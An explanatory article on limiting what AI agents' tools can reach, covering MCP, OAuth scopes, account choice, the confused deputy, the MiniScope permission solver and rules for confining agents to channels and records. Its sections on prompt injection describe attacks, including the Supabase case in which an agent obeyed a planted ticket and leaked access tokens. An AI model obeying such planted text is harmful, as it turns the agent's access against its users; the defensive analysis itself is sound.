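# Limiting What an AI Agent's Tools Can Reach: Channels, Records and Outside Recipients

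## What it means to limit an agent's tools

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is ordinary software, such as a ticket search or a mail sender. The model produces only text, and a separate program runs the tools it calls. An agent reads records, posts messages, sends email and changes files through its tools, so how much good or harm it can do depends on what those tools accept.

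Limiting an agent's tools means restricting them to a chosen part of what they could technically reach. For example, a ticketing tool might be limited to one project instead of the whole system, and an email tool to colleagues instead of any address. The people who set up an agent usually have such a boundary in mind. This boundary is called agent scope, and it consists of the operations, records, channels and recipients they intend the agent to be able to reach.

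The number of agent tools has grown fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A rising share of these tools take actions.

### The Acme assistant

An invented example makes the subject easier to follow. A product team at a company called Acme runs an assistant that keeps people informed about one project, Checkout. It reads the project's tickets (records of bugs and requests), posts summaries in the team's Slack channel, and emails colleagues when a ticket needs their attention. It has four tools: one searches tickets, one opens a ticket, one posts a message and one sends an email. The team wrote down this scope:

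| Operation | Records | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read tickets | Tickets in the Checkout project | None; results go back to the agent |
| Post a message | Content from Checkout tickets | The Slack channel #checkout |
| Send an email | Content from Checkout tickets | Addresses at acme.example, Acme's own domain |

Anything missing from the table is out of scope, so the assistant may not close a ticket, open an inbox or write to a customer. Customers' words still reach the assistant, because Acme's tickets quote their complaints word for word.

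### The path of one tool call

Suppose a team member asks an AI agent to email Dana, a colleague, a summary of the open payment bugs. Several programs, often belonging to different companies, handle the request before the summary reaches Dana's inbox.

A connector links an agent to a service and offers that service's operations as tools. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and a program that offers tools through it is an MCP server. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application that runs the model, and it creates a separate client to connect to each server. The host keeps the full conversation and sends each server only the part it needs.

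The email to Dana then takes this route:

1. The host asks each server for its tools. The reply is a set of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and a format for the arguments. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification lets a server return only those tools that the caller's permissions cover, and the host can drop more before the model sees the list. Leaving a tool out is the earliest way to refuse it.
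2. The model reads the request and the definitions and produces a tool call: the name of the email tool, plus arguments for the recipient, subject and body. Nothing has happened yet. The model could also decline to write the call, though nobody can depend on that, for reasons that come up below.
3. The host receives the call. It can refuse it under a rule, or show it to the user and wait for approval. The specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, but does not require it.
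4. The client sends the call to the MCP server, along with a credential. The server must validate the inputs and control access, so it can turn the call down because the credential is inadequate or because the recipient's address is outside acme.example.
5. The server passes the request to the mail service, using an account there. The service can refuse if that account lacks the right to send.
6. The result comes back. The server or the host can cut it down before the model reads it, which matters little for a sent email and a good deal for a ticket full of customer details.

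The credential the client sends usually comes from OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without learning that person's password. The user signs in at an authorization server and approves a list of permissions, which OAuth calls "scopes". The authorization server then issues an access token, a string the client attaches to every request. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, a server returns error code 401 for a missing or invalid token and should return 403 for a valid token that lacks the needed permission.

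The 403 reply should name the missing permission, and a client that acts for a user should normally respond by requesting a token with broader permissions. The refusal can therefore lead to a consent screen, and a user who clicks through it expands what the agent can do.

An MCP server must accept only tokens meant for itself and must not pass other tokens along, so the mail account it uses needs a separate grant, which somebody must also choose carefully. OAuth is also optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment. Those credentials may be as broad as whoever configured the machine left them.

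An enforcement point is a place outside the model where a program checks a tool call and allows or refuses it. Surapani and colleagues count at least six possible positions, including a sandbox around the running process, and find a trade-off between them. A check close to the model can use information about the task but is easier to bypass. A check close to the service is hard to bypass, but often the only information available there is that the account may send mail, not that the user wanted a summary for Dana.

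### Scope and effective reach

Each step on this route can allow more than the table Acme's team wrote. The agent's effective reach is what its accounts and tools actually let it do, regardless of its written scope.

Through Acme's mail connection, the assistant may be able to reach more people than it has ever written to. Surapani and colleagues observe that an ordinary OAuth permission such as "email.send" does not specify a recipient. If the email tool accepts any string as an address, and no other check intervenes, the assistant can write to anyone with a mailbox. Likewise, if a team lead connected the ticket system with a personal account that can open forty projects, the assistant can open all forty, even if it never has. A log of past calls will not show access that the assistant hasn't used.

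A tool's description is an unreliable guide to what the tool can reach, because it can be vague or out of date. MCP clients must also treat a server's annotations about how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

Reach also includes the power to change permissions. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X. One has to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them. For the Acme assistant, the equivalent check is whether its Slack account can invite people to #checkout. If it can, its messages could reach anyone it can invite.

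The opposite mismatch is a false denial, in which a check may refuse a call that the task legitimately needs, such as an email to a colleague at a subsidiary with a different domain. A team that sees enough false denials will switch the check off. Both kinds of mismatch can also appear in a setup that was right at first, when a tool or service it relies on changes.

### Least privilege

The standard argument for making reach as small as scope, and scope as small as the task, is the half-century-old principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that having fewer privileged programs means fewer unintended interactions between them, and fewer programs to check when someone investigates how a privilege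 was misused.

Two of their other principles are especially useful in practice. Under the first, fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The modern form is the allow-list, a list of permitted items with everything else refused. They argued for this approach because its mistakes are easier to notice. If Acme forgets to put a legitimate address on an allow-list, someone complains within the day. If Acme instead keeps a list of forbidden addresses and forgets one, the mail goes out and probably nobody notices.

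Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Checking only when the user first connects the mail account is not enough, because the agent will later make hundreds of calls that nobody had seen at that point. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

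Least privilege would matter even if agents only ever made honest mistakes. It matters more because other people can steer them.

The classic case predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

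The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the user did not. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its licence and the person running it, and could not specify which one applied to a given write. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its authority on someone else's behalf. Hardy also noted that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the licence.

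His preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, but didn't have one.

An agent is in the compiler's position, but its instructions and data are harder to tell apart. The Tymshare user had to pass a file name in the slot meant for file names, while a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text. Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model wrongly treats as instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

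David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads security staff. SQL injection, an older attack in which data sent to a database runs as a command, can be fixed because databases can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such separation to enforce. He therefore doubts that anyone will fully eliminate prompt injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should assume that, in the worst case, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the tools would allow.

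For Acme, the attacker could be anyone who can file a complaint. A ticket might end with a paragraph asking the reader to email all open tickets to an address at another domain. The customer who wrote it cannot read Acme's tickets, but the assistant can both read them and send mail.

Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to ignore such text makes them propose unauthorized actions less often, and treat it as a useful first filter. But attackers can try repeatedly, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate check gets wrong. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures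 should do better. A rule in ordinary code that rejects every address outside acme.example will keep rejecting them no matter how many times the attacker tries.

### Why the smallest set of rights is hard to find

Agents need least privilege more than most programs do. It is also harder to work out what access to give them, because the principle allows only what the job requires, and an agent's job is not settled in advance.

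Christodorescu and colleagues contrast an agent with a phone app. A developer builds the app for a fixed set of purposes and declares the permissions it needs, and anyone can inspect its code to check whether it needs them. An agent has only a request in plain language, from which it in effect writes a new program each time. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for software projects, saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue, write in the comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write.

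Someone or something has to derive the new policy. Clearing the agent's memory first is secure but discards what the agent has learned. Keeping the memory means working out permissions while it still contains text from strangers.

The designer also cannot freeze the plan at the start. An agent that summarizes issue 745 may discover that the issue depends on another and sensibly read that one too. Like an agent under prompt injection, it has changed course because of something it read. On their account, the two cases differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents are bad at tracing where an instruction came from.

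*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) concludes that static access rules written by hand quickly become inadequate as an agent's plans change. That seems right for a general-purpose assistant that both books travel and edits code. It is much less convincing for Acme, where no sensible plan for reporting on Checkout tickets requires an address outside the company. Even the paper's own design, in which software learns and adjusts the rules for sharing data, keeps a separate layer of fixed rules in case the learned ones go wrong. The more defensible reading of the paper seems to be that an agent should have a fixed outer boundary, with tighter permissions for each task inside it.

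### Five levels of narrowing

An agent's access has several dimensions, so advice to "give it fewer permissions" is vague. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a designer can apply least privilege.

The bluntest limit is the inventory, the set of tools the model can see. A ticket connector might offer twenty operations, including deletion, when Acme's assistant needs only two. Hiding the other eighteen takes little effort and prevents whole classes of accident. It doesn't restrict the tools that remain, so an email tool is as powerful on a list of four as on a list of forty. Surapani and colleagues list stopping at this level as a recurring weakness in deployed systems.

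The next level limits tools to those the current step needs. An assistant whose job includes sending email doesn't need to send any when a team member only wants to know how old a ticket is. Withholding the email tool for that exchange prevents an instruction hidden in the ticket from making the assistant send email.

Most of the Acme table concerns arguments, the values that a call carries. An argument constraint restricts those values. For example, the project must be Checkout, the channel must be #checkout, and the recipient's address must end in acme.example. These constraints put the written scope into a form that a program can test. Ordinary service permissions tend to lack them, since a service often uses the same permission for emailing colleagues and emailing anyone else.

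Designers can also limit what data a tool returns. A search for payment bugs, for example, could return only ticket titles rather than every field, including customers' phone numbers. Information that never reaches the model cannot appear in its later messages, even if a malicious ticket contains instructions to include it.

The last level is sub-agents, which the first agent starts to do part of the work. If the Acme assistant gives a sub-agent a batch of long tickets to summarize, the sub-agent needs to read those tickets but doesn't need to post or send anything. If the system shares the parent's credentials, the sub-agent can post and send anyway, and it is the agent reading the customers' text.

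Each level causes some false denials, delays or interruptions for the user. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to score these drawbacks against the attacks prevented.

### What a limit leaves untouched

Even a well-enforced scope only limits the damage of a wrong action, and the model can still make wrong choices within it. The Acme assistant can stay inside its table and still misread a ticket, announce that a bug is fixed when it is not, or email the wrong Dana. If a customer injects a paragraph telling the assistant to email an outside address, the email will fail. But an injected request for a reassuring message in #checkout may well succeed, because the assistant is meant to post there. Surapani and colleagues describe a related case in which an email call passes every format check but its body contains customer data from a different task.

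David C concludes from this that a system that cannot tolerate the risk remaining after the safeguards may not be a good use of a language model. A team can test this by assuming that an attacker controls every choice within the written scope, then asking whether it could accept the result. At Acme, the attacker could post false statements in one channel, send a flood of internal mail, and show Checkout tickets to employees who shouldn't see them. Most companies could accept that in exchange for a useful assistant. A team whose smallest workable scope included issuing refunds would need to consider the risk more carefully.

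## Choosing the account and the service permissions

Every tool call uses an account and a service permission, which is a right that a service such as Gmail or Slack grants to a connected program. The service allows the call only if both the account and the permission cover it. The account determines which records, channels and mailboxes the agent can reach, and the permission determines what it can do with them. For example, if the account behind Acme's ticket search can open only the Checkout project, the agent can read only Checkout tickets, even with permission to read every ticket. If a vendor has fixed either the account or the permission, a team can often still narrow the other.

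### Whose account the agent uses

Surapani and colleagues point out that when an agent acts, the user who made the request, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be different parties. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, to stay within what that person delegated, and to be open to challenge afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements.

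Consumer assistants mostly use the user's own account. According to OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT*, each user signs in to Slack individually, and ChatGPT can then search only the conversations that user could already open. Sharing a scheduled task passes on the instructions but not the connection, so the recipient has to sign in as well. Nobody can therefore use the assistant to read what they couldn't read themselves. But most people can read a lot. If the agent used the team lead's account, an instruction hidden in one Checkout ticket could direct it to any of the lead's forty projects.

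The service's log shows the user's name, and some services also show that an agent made the call. Slack accepts MCP clients only from registered apps with a fixed ID, partly so that it can link requests to the app in its logs. Without an identifier like this, an investigator who finds a strange email from Dana's account cannot tell whether Dana or the agent wrote it.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, and one account can serve everybody who uses the agent. Setup is quick and nothing breaks when an employee leaves, but every user gets the account's access through the agent. Anthropic describes this arrangement for Claude Tag, a beta product that puts Claude into team chat channels. Anyone in a channel where the shared Google connector is on can ask Claude to read whatever the connected account can see in Drive, Calendar and Gmail. The first such connection goes live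 in every workspace and channel as soon as an administrator saves it, unless the administrator narrows it. If the account can open the finance folder, an intern in one of those channels can ask Claude to read it. This is the confused deputy problem Hardy described, except that the intern doesn't need to trick Claude.

When an agent acts through a service account, the log shows that account's name, regardless of who made the request. Even less is recorded when one agent hands work to another. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, notes that OAuth tokens "carry no delegation chain", so the service authenticates the last program to handle the task and has no record of who passed it on.

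Google's service accounts carry a further risk because an administrator can let one impersonate employees across the company, which is called domain-wide delegation. Claude Tag needs this delegation to connect to Drive, Calendar and Gmail through a service account. Anthropic warns that if the administrator leaves the optional permissions field in the setup form empty, the connector requests Google's general "cloud-platform" permission.

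The third choice is a separate account that only this agent uses and that starts with no access. Anthropic recommends a dedicated Google account for Claude Tag's shared connector because the account can't open existing files or calendars until somebody shares them with it. Google's audit log also lists the account's activity under its own name. At Acme, the team might create an account called checkout-assistant and add it to one project.

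A separate identity still has the service account's basic weakness, because everyone who can talk to the agent shares its reach. The safe rule is to give it access to nothing that its least-trusted user shouldn't see. Its log entries show that the agent acted but not who asked, so the agent product has to record who made each request. The account's permissions also tend to grow. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists a common mistake in which a call fails, somebody widens the permissions without asking whether the call was legitimate, and nobody ever removes the added permissions.

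AWS recommends combining identities. The role that the agent runs under sets the broad limits, and a fixed maximum on that role's permissions holds even if someone later edits its policy. Each task gets temporary credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes and cover only that task. Each call also carries the user's identity, so the resource can apply the user's own limits too. If an intern asked a question, the agent would then be able to use only data the intern is allowed to see, and the log could name both the agent and the intern. This is the best design where it is available, which is mostly inside one cloud whose owner both issues the identities and enforces the rules. Acme buys its ticket system, chat and email from different vendors, so the realistic option for a small team is a separate identity in each.

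### A privileged account at Supabase

Supabase hosts databases that run on Postgres, a widely used database system with row-level security. This feature checks rules for each row of a table, so that a customer can read only their own support messages. Some accounts are exempt from those rules, and a 2025 demonstration showed what happens when an agent uses one.

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from General Analysis. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The agent connects through Supabase's MCP server using the service_role account, which bypasses all row-level rules. One ticket contains instructions from an attacker. The agent follows them, reads a private table of access tokens, and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message that the attacker can read. The database allowed this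 because the account had permission to read that table and add a message.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms the central point, that the server was running at a higher privilege. It disputes that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, which it says remained fully enforced, and adds that no customer had reported a leak. These claims are compatible because row-level security stayed on for customers but does not apply to the account the agent used.

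Supabase had tried to solve the problem on the model's side by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow embedded commands, and by experimenting with classifiers that look for dangerous content. Both reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its read-only mode restricts the account instead. When this mode is on, according to Supabase, the current server runs queries as a Postgres user that cannot write, and turns off the other tools that make changes.

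Willison notes that read-only mode removes the agent's means of getting data back to the attacker. This is true only if the agent has no other way to send data out. An agent that also had an email tool could email the tokens instead. Supabase still calls prompt injection the number one concern in read-only mode, and its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data. Acme can't follow that advice because its assistant has to report on real tickets, so it has to limit what the agent's account can access.

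### Permissions that name an operation and no target

Acme cannot use Slack's permissions to limit its assistant to one channel. Slack publishes the permissions that each tool on its MCP server requires. Sending a message requires chat:write, and the tool can send to any type of conversation. No variant of chat:write covers #checkout alone. Reading has separate permissions for public channels, private channels, group messages and direct messages, so Acme can keep its assistant from reading anyone's direct messages.

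The division does help with one worry from the previous section, that the assistant could enlarge its own audience. OpenAI's list for its Slack app shows separate permissions for inviting people to conversations, so Acme can let the assistant post without letting it invite anyone.

It is harder to tell from their names what Gmail's permissions allow. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) quotes Google's description of gmail.modify, "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account". The permission excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash.

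xAI requests Gmail permissions for its Grok assistant in stages. It starts with gmail.readonly, adds gmail.modify when an administrator enables tools for drafts, trash and labels, and adds gmail.send only when the administrator enables sending. But according to Google's description, gmail.modify already includes the right to send. If an administrator has enabled drafts but not sending, only the lack of a send tool stops Grok from sending mail, and any other program that obtained the token could send it. Google Cloud's Gmail connector for Gemini Enterprise instead requests permissions for reading, sending, drafting, modifying, labels and filter settings all at once, when users authorize it.

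Products other than AI tools also get generous permissions. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examined third-party apps that connect to Microsoft 365 and found that they often had more access than they needed and that vendors disclosed permissions inconsistently.

### Grants tied to chosen items

Some permissions cover only particular items. Google's drive.file permission covers files that a program creates and files that a user opens with it or selects for it in a file picker. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request broad access to Drive for features that only upload, download or delete specific files. GitHub lets users limit a fine-grained personal access token to selected repositories. With Microsoft's Sites.Selected permission, a program cannot access any SharePoint sites until an administrator grants it access to specific ones.

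Permissions that cover only selected items confine an agent much better than a permission over everything. The service itself refuses access to any item that nobody selected, even if an instruction in a document persuades the agent to request it.

But someone has to pick each item. In *Google Drive builtin app verification*, a thread on the forum for the file-copying program rclone, one participant suggests that drive.file would be enough, and another asks how a user would share anything with an app. Rclone runs from a command line, where no picker appears. An agent that works overnight has the same problem, because nobody is there to pick files. Per-item grants also suit a stable collection better than one that keeps growing. Checkout gets new tickets every day, so Acme needs a grant that covers the whole project, which only some ticket systems offer.

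When a service has no such grant, a separate account can have a similar effect. If the team shares just three folders with the agent's account, the agent can read only those folders and whatever colleagues have opened to the whole company, even if it has permission to read every file in Drive.

### Computing the smallest set

Once the account is chosen, somebody still has to choose permissions from the service's list, which can be long. Slack has 84 permissions covering 247 methods. A method is one operation that a program can request, such as sending a message. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses permissions by calculation.

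MiniScope starts from each service's public documentation, which lists the permissions that authorize each method. It inverts this list to find the methods that each permission allows. If permission B allows everything permission A allows and more, MiniScope places A below B. Comparing every pair this way produces a hierarchy with the broadest permissions at the top. Permissions that allow exactly the same methods share a place in it.

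The results often contradict the permissions' names. In Outlook, Mail.Read isn't below Mail.ReadWrite in the hierarchy, although its name suggests a smaller version of the same permission. The structure also varies by service. Google Calendar's 17 permissions form a single tree five levels deep, while Slack, Dropbox and Zoom have many narrow permissions that mostly don't overlap.

Choosing is simple when every method has one narrowest permission and those permissions don't interact. In Google Calendar, though, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached along more than one branch. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the choice as an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Each permission v gets a variable x_v, equal to 1 if the agent receives it and 0 if not. Each also has a cost, which they set to the number of methods it allows. The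 solver then minimizes

Σ cost(v) · x_v

on condition that, for every method in the agent's plan, at least one permission that authorizes it has x_v = 1. When the user has already granted some permissions, the solver fixes those at 1 and looks for the cheapest addition.

A small case shows why this can beat the obvious shortcut. Suppose a task needs methods a and b, and the service offers three permissions:

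| Permission | Methods it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, d | 3 |
| 2 | b, e, f | 3 |
| 3 | a, b, c, d | 4 |

The shortcut picks the narrowest permission for each method the task needs, which is permission 1 for a and permission 2 for b. Together they expose six methods, a to f. Permission 3 alone covers the task and exposes four. The solver adds up the number of methods each permission exposes, compares 3 + 3 = 6 with 4, and picks permission 3.

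Cases like this seem to be rare, at least at Google. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, built 23,448 artificial workflows from Google's published permission tables and took the narrowest option at every step. In 98.8 to 99.5% of them, the resulting set of permissions was as small as one chosen for the whole workflow at once. Microsoft's tables didn't allow the same test.

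The cost formula can make the solver expose more methods than necessary, because it counts a method again for each permission that includes it. Suppose the required methods are a and b. One permission allows a, c, d and e, another allows b, c, d and e, and a third allows a, b and five unrelated methods. The first two together expose only five methods, but the formula gives them a cost of 8. The solver therefore takes the third, which has a cost of 7 and exposes seven methods.

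A more serious problem is that counting methods doesn't measure how much data a permission covers. Google Calendar has one permission for events in general and another for events on calendars that the user owns. The second allows a few extra methods, so MiniScope ranks it as broader, although it applies to fewer calendars. Zhu and colleagues let developers replace the method count with another measure. Without that change, MiniScope would undervalue the per-item grants that confine an agent best.

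### How MiniScope performed

MiniScope sits between the agent and its services and holds the real credentials. The agent begins with no permissions. It submits a plan, the solver works out which permissions are missing, and the user decides whether to grant them. MiniScope then checks each call before passing it to the service.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on ten applications: four from Google (Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Storage), two from Microsoft (Outlook and its calendar), and Slack, Zoom, Notion and Dropbox. The applications were real, but a language model wrote the requests because no public collection of real requests existed. Some requests needed one method, some needed several, and some spanned three applications. The requests covered the available methods well, except in the set that combined Slack, Gmail and Dropbox, where they covered only 15.1%.

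They compared the solver with five language models, each of which received the same plan and the same permission tables and had to name the smallest sufficient set. The commercial models matched the solver 70 to 83% of the time, and the two open-weight models 20 to 34%. For each model they also calculated an overprivilege ratio, the number of methods its choice allowed divided by the number the solver's choice allowed:

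| Model | One application, one method | One application, several methods | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 2.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.94 |

The paper's text gives a range of 1.04 to 2.19, though the lowest entry is 1.03. The solver's choices allowed about 30 methods on average, so a ratio of 2.19 would mean about 36 unneeded methods. On a single application, GPT 5 would allow about one unneeded method. The models did worst with deep hierarchies or several services, and on Outlook they often chose permissions that did not allow the task to be completed.

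All five models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at this. Xu gave six frontier models a list of sufficient sets and asked for the one that granted least. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they avoided any set that contained a smaller sufficient one. That task was easier than MiniScope's test, in which the models had to assemble the set themselves. Cost and predictability are now stronger reasons to use a solver than accuracy. A solver always gives the same answer for the same plan, and text in a malicious ticket cannot influence it directly, though such text can still corrupt the plan that the agent submits.

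The solver is also faster than asking GPT 5 to choose the permissions. Zhu and colleagues report that the solver adds a delay of 1 to 6%, though requests that spanned several applications took 5.23 seconds instead of 4.91, an increase closer to 7%. With GPT 5 choosing the permissions, those requests took 20.50 seconds, and each request cost about $0.063 more. None of these times include waiting for the user.

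A simulation used three months of plausible Gmail requests, written by a language model, to estimate how often four kinds of user would have to answer a permission prompt. The first always granted permanent access, the second always granted access for one use only, the third granted permanent access only for reading, and the fourth was played by a language model given security advice. Depending on the user, 18 to 60% of requests led to a prompt. The model-played user saw a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asks about each method separately. No real person took part, so the figures measure how often prompts appear, not whether anyone reads them.

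MiniScope stops an attack only if the attack needs a permission the agent lacks. In the paper's example, an email about a film night includes an instruction for the agent to delete the message after replying. Deletion needs more access than the user has granted, so the user sees a request for full access to Gmail and can refuse it. If the user had already granted full access, the deletion would go through. Zhu and colleagues exclude from their scope attacks that use another method under the same permission or the same method with different arguments.

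The second exclusion matters most for Acme because an assistant that is allowed to send email can send a ticket to a stranger without any new permission. Zhu and colleagues suggest an extension that would read the recipient from the plan and limit a Slack permission to that channel or person. They leave it optional because they expect so many detailed prompts to tire users. Fatigue is a fair objection to asking a person every time, but it doesn't apply to a rule the team writes once.

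### When there is no single smallest set

A task may have no single smallest sufficient set of permissions. Xu checked for this using tasks generated from the structure of the tables that Microsoft and Google publish. One set counted as smaller than another only if the other also allowed everything it allowed. For 3.2% of the Google tasks and 29.8 to 33.3% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365, several sufficient sets remained and none was smaller than the rest. Real agents may encounter such tasks more or less often.

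For example, either of two permissions is enough to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. The bigquery permission allows 286 methods, of which 144 change something. A read-only permission for Google's whole cloud allows 565 methods, of which 61 change something. A team that is more worried about leaks should probably choose the bigquery permission, and one that is more worried about damage should probably choose the read-only permission. A solver can't make this choice unless it is given the team's priority, and ranking permissions by the number of methods they allow implicitly assumes one.

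An agent can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel under a permission that allows 6 operations or one that allows 265. Microsoft assigns each permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the scale is too coarse to help much. The two minimal choices for listing and creating permission grants are both level 4, though one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that programs can call) and the other reaches 11.

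Xu recommends showing the alternative permissions to whoever approves the access. The approver should also see how many operations each one allows. Models picked the permission with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw the number of operations. Xu didn't test people, but it would be surprising if they did better from the names alone.

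### The ChatGPT and Claude connectors, then and now

Zhu and colleagues also ran their solver on the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025. They compared the methods that each connector's requested permissions allowed with the methods allowed by the smallest set that could run its tools. Six connectors asked for more than they needed:

| Connector | Methods allowed | Methods under the smallest set |
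|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google files | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested only the permissions they needed. ChatGPT's connectors could modify and delete emails and events, although the interface advertised only read access.

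These figures describe 2025, and the products have changed a lot since. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT now requests the Google permissions needed for the actions that a workspace's administrators have enabled, so an administrator can avoid granting a permission by disabling every action that needs it. In August 2026, Notebookcheck found ChatGPT requesting gmail.modify and permission to edit Calendar events. The same month, OpenAI began letting users connect several Google accounts at once, so one conversation can reach both a work and a personal inbox.

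The tools can also do more now. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, a reporter found that ChatGPT can send a Gmail message once the user approves it. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can send, reply to and forward emails, and share, move and trash files in Drive. Claude asks before each of these actions by default, though owners of business plans can let members turn that off.

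Part of the 2025 mismatch between permissions and tools is gone because the products now use the access they were requesting. By MiniScope's measure this is an improvement, since the permissions fit the tools better. But it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about a hostile email, because ChatGPT's Gmail connection can still change a mailbox and the model now has a tool for sending from it.

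### What Acme can settle at this stage

Acme's best starting point is to give the assistant a separate identity in each of the three services. In the ticket system, the assistant's account can read the Checkout project and has no role in any other. In Slack, it gets chat:write, with no permission to read conversations or invite people. The agent product records which team member made each request, since none of the three services will have that information.

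The assistant only needs to send email, and Gmail has a permission for that, gmail.send. But the ready-made connectors from OpenAI, xAI and Google Cloud all request permission to read email too. Acme can write its own small connector, or it can accept the extra permission on a mailbox that belongs to the assistant and contains almost nothing. If it uses a ready-made connector, it should keep the reading tools switched off, because anyone who learns the address could email the assistant instructions.

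Even with these settings, the assistant can still post outside #checkout and email any address. Slack's permission can't be restricted to particular channels, nor Gmail's to particular domains, so Acme has to set those two limits somewhere else.

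## Confining an agent to particular channels, projects and records

Slack's permission to post covers every conversation, so Acme needs its own rule to keep the assistant in #checkout. The rule could identify the channel by its name, its ID, the workspace that contains it, or the assistant's membership in it. These may all describe the same channel when the team writes the rule, but they can refer to different channels as soon as someone creates, renames or moves one.

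### Ways to name a permitted set

A fixed identifier is a code that a service assigns to an item when someone creates it. Slack channels, Google's shared drives and Microsoft's groups all have one. A rule that lists identifiers keeps working after a channel is renamed, and the rule doesn't cover a new channel until somebody adds its code. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, and it is hard to review because people can't tell from a string of letters and digits whether it is the right channel.

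A name pattern covers every item whose name matches it. For example, inc-* covers all channels whose names begin with "inc-". Nobody has to update the rule when a new incident channel opens, but anyone who can rename a channel can change what the rule covers.

Containers are larger units such as workspaces, shared drives and projects, and a rule that names one covers everything in it. Such a rule suits the Checkout project, which gets new tickets every day. Anyone who moves a ticket into the project also gives the assistant access to it, perhaps without knowing that the assistant exists.

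A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that people or software attach to a document or email. Unlike containers, labels can pick out a few secret files scattered across many folders. But a rule that excludes items labelled confidential misses any confidential item that is unlabelled. Labels are also much less useful outside the organisation that applied them. Microsoft lets an organisation put one label on each item, and guests and people from other organisations can't see it in their apps.

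Finally, a rule can depend on membership, for example by letting an agent read any channel it belongs to. Anyone who can invite the agent to a channel can then expand what it can read.

| Named by | A new item | A renamed item | A moved item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed identifier | Stays out until someone lists it | No change | Usually no change |
| Name pattern | Is covered if its name fits | May enter or leave | No change |
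| Container | Is covered at once | No change | Enters or leaves |
| Sensitivity label | Has no label until someone adds one | No change | Normally keeps its label |
| Membership | Stays out until someone adds the agent | No change | Depends on whether membership carries over |

When a colleague opens a channel to guests, its ID, name, workspace and label stay the same, and so does the agent's membership. A rule based on any of these five therefore keeps applying unchanged, even though more people can now read what the agent posts.

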